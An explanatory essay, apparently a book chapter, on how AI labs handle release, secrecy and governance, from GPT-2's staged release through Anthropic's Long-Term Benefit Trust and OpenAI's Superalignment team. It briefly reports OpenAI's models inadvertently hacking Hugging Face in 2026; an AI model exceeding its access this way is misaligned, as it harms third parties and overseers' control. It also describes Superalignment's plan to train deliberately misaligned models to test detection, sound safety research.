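Many machine-learning researchers thought the announcement was a bid for attention. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created a popular AI programming library, was among those calling it a publicity stunt. The computer scientist Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of using danger as clickbait. OpenAI had briefed selected journalists in advance on condition that they publish nothing before a set time. The Next Web acknowledged that this is normal practice. It led to a burst of alarming headlines on the same day.

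Zachary Lipton (2019), a machine-learning researcher, thought both sides might be partly right. In a blog post, he accepted that the articles GPT-2 wrote could have genuinely worried OpenAI's staff. But he considered the model ordinary scientific progress that dozens of good labs might have matched within a month or two, and he could not see what OpenAI gained by withholding it. When a reader pointed out that OpenAI had expected others to copy the model and only wanted to start a discussion, Lipton replied that a publicity campaign was the wrong way to start a serious discussion.

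Others defended OpenAI. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that considering how people might misuse a model was the only sustainable way for AI research to progress. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, made the case for release in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), but said he did not know whether OpenAI should have released the model. According to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, people who worked on AI policy mostly welcomed the decision to withhold it.

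The criticism shows how strong the norm of openness was. Researchers complained that OpenAI had made its results harder to check, and OpenAI felt it had to keep explaining itself. OpenAI benefited from the publicity, and its posts about GPT-2 ended with invitations to apply for jobs. But if it had wanted only publicity, it would have had little reason to spend the next nine months arranging outside studies and publishing progress reports, which attracted much less attention.

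### The people who copied GPT-2

By August more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2. Most kept their versions private, but two master's students at Brown University published theirs while OpenAI was still withholding its largest version. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how the pair trained a model of the same size with about $50,000 of cloud computing, although neither had worked on language models before. Their model performed about as well as the original on most tests.

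The students argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on GPT-2 being hard to copy, and they had just shown that it wasn't. They also believed that large language models were the best tools for recognising text written by similar models, so withholding them would slow efforts to detect such text. Google supplied the computing but did not endorse the project. The students had to build their own collection of web pages to replace OpenAI's unpublished one. In 2023 people were still downloading the students' collection close to 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023).

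Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, trained a model the same size as the full GPT-2. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he promised to release it on 1 July 2019 unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He decided against releasing it after talking to OpenAI and other researchers. Tests had shown that his model was much weaker than GPT-2. On one test, where lower scores are better, it scored 109 and GPT-2 scored 8.6. In *Addendum* Leahy explained that someone might still use his model as a shortcut to a stronger one, and that releasing it would undermine his argument for caution.

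Leahy's decision is a small example of a norm at work. Other researchers persuaded him to give up the fame of being first, though OpenAI had no power over him. Several organisations showed similar restraint. Hugging Face, which hosts and shares AI models, chose not to release a large GPT-2. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington at first withheld the largest versions of Grover, a model that writes fake news so that researchers can learn to detect it. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator.

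Nvidia trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as GPT-2. Models larger than GPT-2 were public by November, so withholding it no longer protected anyone. OpenAI completed the release as planned to give others an example of the whole process.

The cost of copying GPT-2 then fell quickly. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) describes how Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, could retrain the model's smallest version. By January 2026 he could match the full model for about $73 (gu-log, *Karpathy Trained GPT-2 for Just $72*, 2026). Staged release can therefore delay copying by months, and a lab needs a plan for using that time.

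MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) collected reactions to the staged release that August. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought it had achieved little because the work was so easy to copy, but that it might set a useful precedent. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, applauded the intention but questioned the publicity. OpenAI concluded that coordination between labs was "difficult, but possible", and expected staged release and sharing with partners to become a foundation of responsible publication.

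### Rules for the whole field

OpenAI began working on wider rules with the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies, universities and campaign groups. In 2021 the Partnership published six recommendations. It asked researchers to disclose more about the possible effects of their work, research leaders to consider harm earlier in a project, and conferences to consider harm when choosing papers. But the Partnership could not enforce the recommendations, and a lab could follow them all and still publish a dangerous result.

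NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, had more influence because researchers' careers depend partly on getting papers into it. In 2020 it required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact on society, including possible harms. A year later it replaced the statement with a checklist that still included a question about negative effects. Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues collected all the 2020 statements and concluded that such a rule needs clear guidance and better incentives. Authors have little to gain by explaining why their paper might be dangerous, and may know little about its social effects. They also write the statement after the research is done, when it is too late to change it.

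*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford, suggested a neutral board to decide who could test a model during a staged release. Testers chosen by the lab may worry that they will lose access if they report unflattering results. An independent board would remove that worry and could admit people whom the lab would not think of or would prefer to avoid. The labs did not set up such a board. CSET observed that researchers had agreed on no firm publication norms in 2019, and this remained true afterwards.

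### Selling access instead of releasing the model

OpenAI found a more lasting way to limit access when it released GPT-3 in 2020. It published a paper that gave the model's size and described its training, but kept the weights (the values of the model's parameters) on its own servers. Customers sent text through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another, and OpenAI ran the model and returned the answer.

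This is close to the central provider that Brundage and colleagues had proposed two years earlier. Toby Shevlane, then a researcher at Oxford, later called such arrangements structured access. A lab that controls the servers can screen customers, watch for suspicious requests, add new safeguards and close an abuser's account. Once a lab publishes the weights, anyone with suitable computers can run and retrain the model, and the lab cannot take it back.

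Attempts to release a model while restricting access to its weights have often failed. Stability AI at first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service and planned to release the weights later. Someone leaked them after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA language model to approved researchers in February 2023, and the weights were circulating publicly within about a week.

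OpenAI gave three reasons for offering GPT-3 through an API. Selling access would help pay for its research, few outsiders could afford to run such a large model, and controlling the servers would make it easier to respond to misuse. API access served both safety and profit, which helps explain why this form of caution lasted when staged release of weights did not. But outsiders could no longer tell from the decision alone how much safety had mattered. API access also made independent research harder, because researchers who could only send requests to the model could not examine how it worked inside.

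### Telling safety from commercial secrecy

OpenAI withheld much more about GPT-4. Its technical report in March 2023 left out the model's size and design, the computing power used, the data and the training method. OpenAI cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications". In an interview with The Verge that month, Sutskever said competition was a more important reason than safety, though he expected this to change. He also said OpenAI had been wrong to share so much in its early years, because it would be unwise to give away something as powerful as AGI.

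Sutskever's candour is unusual. When a lab gives both reasons, or only the more respectable one, it helps to ask who would benefit from the missing information. A working method for breaking into computers would mainly help attackers, while a model's size or a cheaper way to train it would mainly help rivals. It also helps to check whether the lab still publishes safety results that make it look bad, since a lab that withholds dangerous details to protect the public has no reason to hide that its model failed a test.

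By the first measure, much of the secrecy about GPT-4 was commercial. Knowing how many parameters it had would not have helped a fraudster write a convincing email. OpenAI did better on the second measure. It published a long system card describing the model's tests, risks and safeguards, with examples of harmful answers from early versions. It also planned to share further details with outsiders who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

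But information that helps rivals can also be a safety concern. Someone who fears a race to build AGI may want to keep training methods from less careful competitors, and will withhold the same details as someone who only wants to protect sales. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. It also said it had trained its first Claude model in spring 2022 and put safety research ahead of releasing it. That decision gave OpenAI time to release ChatGPT first, and giving up a chance to release first is better evidence of a lab's motive than the reasons the lab states.

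Google DeepMind's practice became harder to defend as caution. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing current and former researchers, reported that the lab had introduced tougher reviews of papers and a six-month embargo on "strategic" research into generative AI. Six months is a long time in a commercial race, but few defences against misuse would be ready by then. One employee also told the newspaper that DeepMind had blocked a paper showing that Google's Gemini model was less capable or less safe than its rivals. If so, the lab was withholding the kind of result that a safety norm would require it to share.

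The same employee said DeepMind had blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because publishing it might have looked like an attack on a competitor. A person close to the lab denied that it suppressed research on security flaws, and said it routinely published such work after giving the affected company time to respond. DeepMind still published hundreds of papers a year. The newspaper relied on anonymous sources, but staff had little reason to invent an embargo that slowed their own careers.

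Other labs have published results that embarrassed them. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, Anthropic reported that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than its own models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. In July 2026, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face. The next month, OpenAI published a report admitting that it could have acted sooner to prevent the hack (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). OpenAI could not have kept the attack secret, because Hugging Face already knew about it, but it did not have to disclose its own mistake.

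### Labs that release their weights

Labs never reached a general agreement to withhold model weights. Meta released Llama 2 for most commercial uses in July 2023 and larger models after that. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, argued in 2024 that open models would be safer because more people could examine them. He also said that Meta's business was not selling access to models, so giving them away did not undercut its revenue. Commercial interest can therefore favour openness as well as secrecy. A year later he wrote that more advanced AI would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released.

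Chinese labs increased the pressure on other labs to release model weights. In January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that rivalled some of OpenAI's best, and a paper explaining how it had trained the model to reason. Altman soon said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models and needed a different strategy. That August OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first language model with public weights since GPT-2.

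OpenAI postponed the release of gpt-oss for more safety tests. Its researchers retrained the model to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, as a determined attacker might. Even then, it did worse than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its threshold for high risk in those fields. The retrained model was at most slightly better at biology than other open models.

This was a more demanding test than anything OpenAI had done with GPT-2, because the researchers tried to produce the worst case themselves instead of waiting to see what others did. But they still judged the model partly against what was already public, so each release by a less cautious lab makes the next one easier to justify. The norm of withholding weights fails when rivals drop it. Careful testing before release is more likely to last, because a lab can do it and still compete.

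### Hacking and cryptography in 2026

By 2026 AI models could find serious flaws in software, which made the comparison with computer security much more exact. On 1 September OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), it planned to release the model widely but limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first. This new form of staged release gives some customers abilities that others lack, whereas in 2019 everyone received a weak model first and only a few partner groups had early access to the strong one. The Stanford report's question about who should choose the testers matters more here, because early access gives a company a head start in repairing its own systems.

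Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret and proves who sent it, offers the clearest test so far of a lab's motives. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks that its researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other improved on an existing attack against a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so Anthropic could publish both without endangering anyone.

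On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet, with the help of unreleased models, but this time they withheld the methods. In their joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026), they said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They also said they had restricted access to the findings and were strengthening safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rely on different mathematics.

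According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, these discoveries prompted a National Security Agency (NSA) warning three days earlier. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, reported that the government and the labs coordinated their statements after a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets.

The labs' decision fits the 2018 proposal. An attacker could use the methods, and a delay gives organisations time to move their systems to the newer standards. Both companies plan to finish their own move in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Anthropic had also recently published papers on a different kind of cryptography, so it was choosing what to withhold case by case. The two rivals made the announcement together, so they were probably not seeking an advantage over each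 other.

Commercial motives may still have played some part. The labs also withheld the exact dates of their discoveries, which would be of little use to someone trying to break a cipher but might show competitors how fast the labs' unreleased models were improving. The announcement advertised the power of those models, much as critics said the GPT-2 announcement had in 2019. This time, though, the government had issued its own warning, which gave the labs an obvious reason to explain what it meant.

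Secrecy makes such claims hard to check. Cryptography Engineering (2026), a specialist blog, explained in July that anyone could test the attack on HAWK by running the code against a weaker version of the scheme and seeing whether it recovered the keys. Subtler results, such as the one on AES, may need a computer-checked proof and experts to confirm that the proof states the right theorem. People without access to December's findings cannot run either kind of check, so they have to trust the companies and the officials who have seen the evidence.

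Those officials have different interests from a browser's maker, who wants a flaw repaired. The NSA protects American networks but also breaks into foreign ones, and an unpublished weakness could help it break in. Its public call for a faster move to the new standards suggests that it put defence first in this case. The labs defended their research by arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that laboratories in other countries could make the same discoveries. In computer security, the person who finds a flaw usually publishes it once the repair is ready. Anthropic and OpenAI set no date for publishing their methods, although they set one for protecting their own systems.

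## Staff pipelines into the labs

Connor Leahy kept his copy of GPT-2 private because other researchers talked him out of releasing it. People who worried about AI risk helped like-minded people get jobs at the labs, hoping they would persuade their colleagues in the same way. The 80,000 Hours career guide *Should you work at a leading AI company?*, still online in May 2024, listed the "possibility of shaping the lab's approach to governance, security, and standards" among the advantages of joining a lab.

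### From universities and fellowships to the labs

Open Philanthropy began with universities. Dewey said in 2017 that computer science departments already had people with the right skills for alignment research, so the funder could pay professors who would involve their students. Its largest academic grants went to Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and to Yoshua Bengio and colleagues at a machine-learning institute in Montreal. It also planned its first fellowship for doctoral students. Dewey thought supporting these students was among the best ways to prepare even if powerful AI arrived soon, because they had most of the necessary skills and only needed to start on the right problems.

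The funder chose academic projects through long conversations with professors and students because it found its interests hard to explain any other way. The students it funded therefore also learned how it thought about the risks.

Dewey found no natural academic home for research on strategy and policy, and admitted that Open Philanthropy was not sure how to build that field. Open Philanthropy did fund the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which closed in 2024. Several of the institute's researchers moved to labs. Miles Brundage, who led the 2018 report on malicious use of AI, joined OpenAI that same year. Jade Leung also joined OpenAI, and Allan Dafoe, who had founded the institute's AI governance group, went to DeepMind. Rohin Shah joined DeepMind after a doctorate at the Berkeley centre.

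80,000 Hours helped people find such jobs through career guides, free individual advice and a job board. It disclosed in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) that its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The same funder also supported the students and, for three years, OpenAI.

MATS, a research fellowship that began later, pairs people entering the field with experienced mentors. It received about 2,200 applications for its summer 2026 group and made about 120 offers. Software based on language models screened and scored the applications, and mentors then ranked the remaining candidates. Longterm Wiki puts the cost at about $27,000 per scholar.

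### Where the alumni went

MATS has published more about its alumni than most such programmes, but its surveys do not establish how many joined the leading labs.

*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* covers a survey of alumni whose groups finished before the winter of 2023–24. Roughly 80 people seem to have responded. Three said they were working on AI capabilities, or making AI systems more powerful. Two worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires most of its abilities, though one combined this with alignment work. The third worked at an incubator for start-ups intended to improve safety. MATS first counted five alumni working on capabilities and later corrected the number.

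The spring 2024 extension of the programme had 36 scholars. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that five months later, 61% were working full-time on AI safety and another 22% were doing some related work. A third were doing independent research, so working in AI safety often did not mean working at a lab.

A larger survey in the third quarter of 2025 drew 123 responses, and MATS analysed 106 of them by group. The results table has a "frontier lab" column, with figures from 50% to 100%, but no definition of the term. The same table links at least 83% of every group to an AI safety organisation, so the two categories must overlap heavily. Some groups were tiny, and one had only four respondents. MATS warned that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to answer, and advised readers to treat the results as an upper bound on its impact.

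Even a reliable count of lab employees would include both people who train more powerful models and people who test them for dangerous behaviour as placements, although their effects might be opposite. The surveys also include little information about how long people stayed, how senior they became, or whether they ever changed a lab's decision.

### How newcomers can carry a norm

The simplest way to bring a norm into a lab is to hire people who already hold it. A researcher who already believes that labs should test models before release needs no persuading, and may be surprised and annoyed when a manager skips the tests. But labs tend to hire people who believe in what the company is doing. 80,000 Hours warns job seekers that lab employees will be excited to describe the good their work does, and that most will be honest but unrepresentative.

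Shared reading and friendships can then sustain the norm. Colleagues who have read *Superintelligence* and worked on the same problems can raise concerns with each other without first explaining why anyone should care. In MATS's 2025 survey, 32 people credited the programme with better research skills, 24 with professional connections, and 21 with a reference from a mentor. Friends at different labs can also compare how their employers behave. The drawbacks of such closeness were already visible in 2017, when Karnofsky shared a house with two employees of the lab he was about to help oversee.

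The number of concerned employees at a lab matters because a lone objector is easy to ignore. 80,000 Hours suggested that a concerned employee could become part of a company's "conscience", especially at a small one. Ten such people would make up a sixth of a lab of 60, but an entire MATS group of 120 joining Google DeepMind's staff of about 6,000 would make up only 2%. If a pipeline grows more slowly than the labs, the people it supplies become a smaller share of the staff each year.

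Staff gain the most influence when they are promoted into senior roles. Google's senior policy staff never answered Turner's plan for the Pentagon contract, whereas Anthropic's leaders could turn down the same demand themselves. A pipeline that fills only the safety team may therefore have little effect on decisions, even if the team writes many well-argued memos.

### Equity, loyalty and changing roles

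Labs pay much of their compensation in equity (shares or rights linked to them), so staff have a personal interest in the company's value. Suppose an engineer holds $4 million of shares and thinks a model needs three more months of testing. If the delay would reduce the company's value by 5%, persuading the lab to wait would cost the engineer $200,000. 80,000 Hours found that pay at the labs, and the extra reward for staying several years, had kept some people in their jobs longer than they thought right, an effect known as "golden handcuffs".

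Before May 2024, departing OpenAI employees also risked losing their equity unless they agreed not to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. OpenAI ended the practice after a public outcry.

Wealth can also make people freer, because an employee who has sold enough shares to live on can resign without worrying about rent. By June 2026 some Anthropic staff had done this through private sales, and a stock market listing was likely to let many more do so, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. Equity probably restrains people most while they expect it to rise sharply or cannot yet sell it, as was the case at Anthropic for much of 2026. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in May, and by October there were reports that a listing could value it at more than $2 trillion (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist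 Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

Attachment to colleagues can change people's views even when money isn't a factor. Some of the experts 80,000 Hours consulted feared that employees would come to take the risks less seriously just because their colleagues did. Colleagues may also have good arguments, so a change of mind doesn't prove that someone gave in to social pressure. 80,000 Hours advised lab staff to keep friends outside the company and to avoid talking only to people whose income depended on its success.

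People who set out to do safety work can also end up in other jobs. 80,000 Hours had heard of companies encouraging applicants for safety roles to apply for other positions instead. The two MATS alumni on pretraining at Anthropic show how a safety programme can supply people who make models stronger. A worker might make several such moves, each for a sensible reason, such as learning how the most advanced models work, and finish in a job they would have refused at the start.

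### The split that created Anthropic

The pipeline's largest result was a new lab, Anthropic. Longterm Wiki lists seven founders, all from OpenAI: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Chris Olah, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish. 80,000 Hours attributes the 2021 departures from OpenAI partly to differing views on safety. Dario Amodei and Olah had been among Karnofsky's advisers in 2016. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, also invested in Anthropic.

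OpenAI lost the person who had started its safety team and the policy director who had defended the staged release of GPT-2. Christiano and Karnofsky also left that year, so OpenAI no longer had much of its personal connection to the early funders, although its alignment research continued.

The loss of Anthropic's founders may have mattered more in November 2023, when OpenAI's board needed employees to accept Altman's removal. The founders had been senior and respected, and some had already clashed with Altman. If they had stayed, they might have persuaded others to wait for an explanation. But they would still have been a small minority, and Altman might have forced them out before then.

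Staff continued to move from rival labs to Anthropic. *Anthropic sets the pace in the talent race* reported that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. For DeepMind the ratio was nearly 11 to 1. Anthropic kept 80% of its employees for at least two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. If the most cautious people are the most likely to move, this strengthens norms at Anthropic and weakens them at its rivals. But the figures don't distinguish between motives, and a fast-growing company attracts engineers for reasons unrelated to safety.

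At Anthropic, people from this circle could build a company around their own expectations. They held back their first Claude model in 2022 and refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026, and OpenAI and DeepMind later adopted policies similar to their scaling policy. They also added another strong competitor to the race. After a close reading of the company's filing for its stock market listing, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that its core plan was to use AI to build better AI, and that it expected to lose to rivals if the plan failed. He thought the company played down in the filing both the dangers and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

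Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September 2026 to draw attention to what he considered irresponsible AI development, as Ammon News reported in *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026).

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders had seen how much depends on who controls a lab. They made the company a public benefit corporation, the form that OpenAI's business adopted in 2025. Anthropic wrote in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it did not think this was enough, because the law lets directors put the public ahead of profit but gives the public no way to hold them to account if they don't.

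In 2023 Anthropic created a trust with five seats for trustees who own no shares in the company. The Trust holds a special class of stock that carries no right to profits but lets it elect some of the company's directors, and eventually a majority. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and the trustees choose their successors in consultation with the company, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

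Critics doubted that the Trust could resist investors. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, AI Lab Watch pointed out that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it, and that Anthropic had not published the details. In *Anthropic's corporate structure* (October 2026), the pseudonymous writer loops found no such power in the company's certificate of incorporation. Any mechanism for dissolving the Trust would have to be in the trust agreement, which was still not public.

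The trustees have changed almost completely. Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. Christiano left in April 2024 to join the US government's AI Safety Institute. Two more of the first trustees, Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson, left later. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge, joined the Trust and left in August 2026 to become an Anthropic executive. There is no sign that he had been lenient as a trustee, but a trustee who might want a job at the company is less independent than one who owns no shares and doesn't want a job there.

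By late October the trustees were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. One seat was empty. None of the four is known mainly for work on AI safety, and Mowshowitz described the Trust as a good body for governance but not for AI safety. People who have run large institutions may be better than alignment researchers at standing up to a chief executive. But they will need specialists to tell them when a model is dangerous, and most of those specialists work for the company.

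The Trust also took years to gain its promised majority on the board, then lost it when a director resigned. It had gained the majority when it chose Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, as its fourth director on a board of seven. By October 2026 one of those four seats was vacant, which left three directors chosen by the Trust and three others, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie.

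### Who votes after the listing

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. It has five classes of common stock, only one of which the public can buy (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The table is based on Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for the share sale.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Right to profits |
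|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public and other ordinary shareholders | One per share on general matters | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters | No |
| E | Staff other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

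The founders' 50.1% lets them choose the three directors whom the Trust does not. The Trust's four directors can outvote those three if they agree, but one of the four holds a specially designated seat. When the Trust fills that seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and ask employees to vote on it, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by 凤凰网 in *Anthropic上市在即* (2026).

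With support from the committee and the staff, the founders could therefore keep the Trust's preferred candidate out of the fourth seat. If a director friendly to the founders took that seat, they would have four of the seven votes. Mowshowitz likewise concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

OpenAI's employees reversed their board's decision in 2023 by threatening to leave. Anthropic has given its employees a formal role in any similar dispute, so whom it hires directly affects its governance. Equity does too, because many of the employees who can vote also own shares that pay, although the shares that carry the staff vote do not. Employees who joined because of AI risk might be more willing to support a Trust that wanted to slow the company down than those who joined later for the pay.

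The arrangement protects Anthropic's leaders from outside investors who want faster growth. It offers less protection against the leaders, at least while most of the founders remain. If the founders cannot reach a majority among themselves, their votes are split in the same proportions as those of ordinary shareholders. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run the company once enough founders have left. The founders have planned for their norms to outlast them, but the trustees have not yet shown publicly that they would overrule the company on safety.

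It is also unclear which decisions would reach the board. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (*As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026) that he had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. He called the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

### Should worried people take these jobs?

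Some effective altruists had long objected to sending people to the labs. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* accused 80,000 Hours of advertising engineering support and policy lobbying jobs as AI safety jobs, without warning applicants about the companies' conduct. At the time, 80,000 Hours believed that even a non-safety role could be the best career step for some of its readers because of the skills and contacts it offered.

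80,000 Hours also changed its advice. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (Koehler, 2024) explains that the organization became more worried about frontier companies because OpenAI's board failed to remove Altman, and then senior safety staff left and details of the company's exit agreements became public. 80,000 Hours began revising its guide in May 2024 and published the new version in August.

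In July, before the revision appeared, Raemon's *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* (2024) argued that OpenAI had been too manipulative and reckless to deserve help with recruitment. The job board's manager replied that listing a job did not endorse the employer. The board had already cut its OpenAI listings to direct safety work and information security, on the grounds that protecting models from theft is useful even at a careless company. Critics answered that readers would see the listings as endorsements anyway, and that OpenAI could call almost any job "alignment". 80,000 Hours kept the listings but strengthened its disclaimers.

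In its revised guide, 80,000 Hours calls the question "complicated" but still thinks some safety, governance and security roles are among the most valuable jobs available, because lab staff have better access to advanced models, computing power and expert colleagues. It tells readers to avoid most other roles, including sales, fundraising and research that makes models stronger, unless they have great confidence in the company's leaders. It also rejects the excuse that someone else would do a harmful job anyway, since a lab presumably hires the person it expects to do the work best.

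Opponents consider even safety jobs a mistake. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* argues that no lab has a workable plan for aligning AI smarter than people, that one more researcher is unlikely to change this, and that confidentiality agreements may keep useful discoveries inside the company. This objection applies most strongly to a researcher whose work mainly makes a product more attractive, and less to someone who secures a model against theft or publishes evidence that the company's safeguards do not work.

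In the new guide, 80,000 Hours also gave up much of the original hope of changing labs from within. It now says that influencing a company's culture "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to join, though it can be a bonus. This is more realistic after 2023. Limiting people to safety roles keeps them away from work that speeds up AI, but also from many of the jobs that lead to control over budgets and releases.

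80,000 Hours has since increased its focus on AI. In July 2026 it stopped advertising mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change, as it announced in *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026). It thought transformative AI might well arrive within five years and called the situation "all-hands-on-deck". In November its board listed 39 jobs at Anthropic and 28 each at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, all in safety, policy or security. It also listed 17 at FAR AI, a nonprofit research group.

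In *What should you do next?*, 80,000 Hours urges people already at the labs to use their influence, which it warns "may disappear soon". One of its examples is a group of current OpenAI employees whose complaints about OpenAI's political activities led the company to make commitments. Another is Leung, who left OpenAI and is now chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute. If AI can soon do most of a lab's research, as OpenAI has predicted, the lab's managers will have less reason to fear researchers resigning.

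## How much independence and computing power safety teams kept

A researcher worried about safety who joins a lab gains colleagues and information, but no control over what the lab builds. To affect decisions, a safety team needs computing power to train and run the AI systems it studies. It also needs to reach the lab's leaders without going through managers whose job is to release products on time. OpenAI made a public promise about computing power in 2023 and has since reorganised its safety teams several times.

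### The promise to Superalignment

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment and gave it four years to work out how people could control superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike. Sutskever also sat on OpenAI's board, so the team began with unusually direct access to the company's leadership.

In *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI endorsed Leike's view that RLHF would not be enough. The team wanted to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, and then use vast amounts of computing to expand that research. It would first have to:

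- train the system, with other AI models helping to judge work that people find hard to evaluate;
- search automatically for bad behaviour, and for signs of trouble inside the model;
- deliberately train misaligned models, to confirm that its tests would catch them.

Each step required training or running large models many times. OpenAI promised to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to the work over four years.

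OpenAI's promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered a fixed amount of computing power. If OpenAI had ten times as much by 2027, 20% of the 2023 total would be 2% of the new one. OpenAI also expected "many teams to contribute", so it could argue that work outside Superalignment counted. Most people, including some close to the company, still understood the promise to be for that team. OpenAI encouraged this reading later in 2023, when it told the UK's AI Safety Summit about Superalignment and said it planned to dedicate the 20% "to this effort".

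It was also unclear when the team would get its share. If OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips, the team might get 20,000 every year, 5,000 every year, or 1,000 to 2,000 a year for three years and the remaining 14,000 to 17,000 in the fourth. One person familiar with the team's work told Kahn (*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, 2024) that nobody had ever explained which of these the company meant. Under the last schedule, nobody could have shown that OpenAI had broken its promise until the four years were nearly over.

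### What the team received

About six people familiar with the Superalignment team told Kahn that it never got close to 20%. OpenAI gave it a much smaller share of the ordinary computing budget, which managers reviewed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between reviews, but senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1–2%, according to a summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*.

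In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves. But one of Kahn's sources said the shortage of chips held up the team's more ambitious ideas.

Five sources said the shortage got worse after OpenAI's board tried to remove Altman in November 2023. Sutskever, who had voted for the removal, did not return to work after Altman came back, and the team lost the only member with enough standing to argue for its computing power. But another source said the team had struggled to get computing power from the start, which would mean that Sutskever's seat on the board had not secured enough of it either.

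Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some feared for their jobs or equity. They may also have resented losing an internal fight. But they agreed on the main point, and Leike supported it under his own name.

### Leike's resignation

Leike resigned in May 2024, two days after Sutskever's departure. He wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's "core priorities", until they "finally reached a breaking point", as OODA Loop quotes him. He added that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power, that its research had become harder and harder to do, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

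Goldman (2024) reports that Leike ended by telling the employees who were staying at OpenAI that he was counting on them to "ship" the cultural change that was needed. Leike was appealing to a norm he thought his colleagues already shared.

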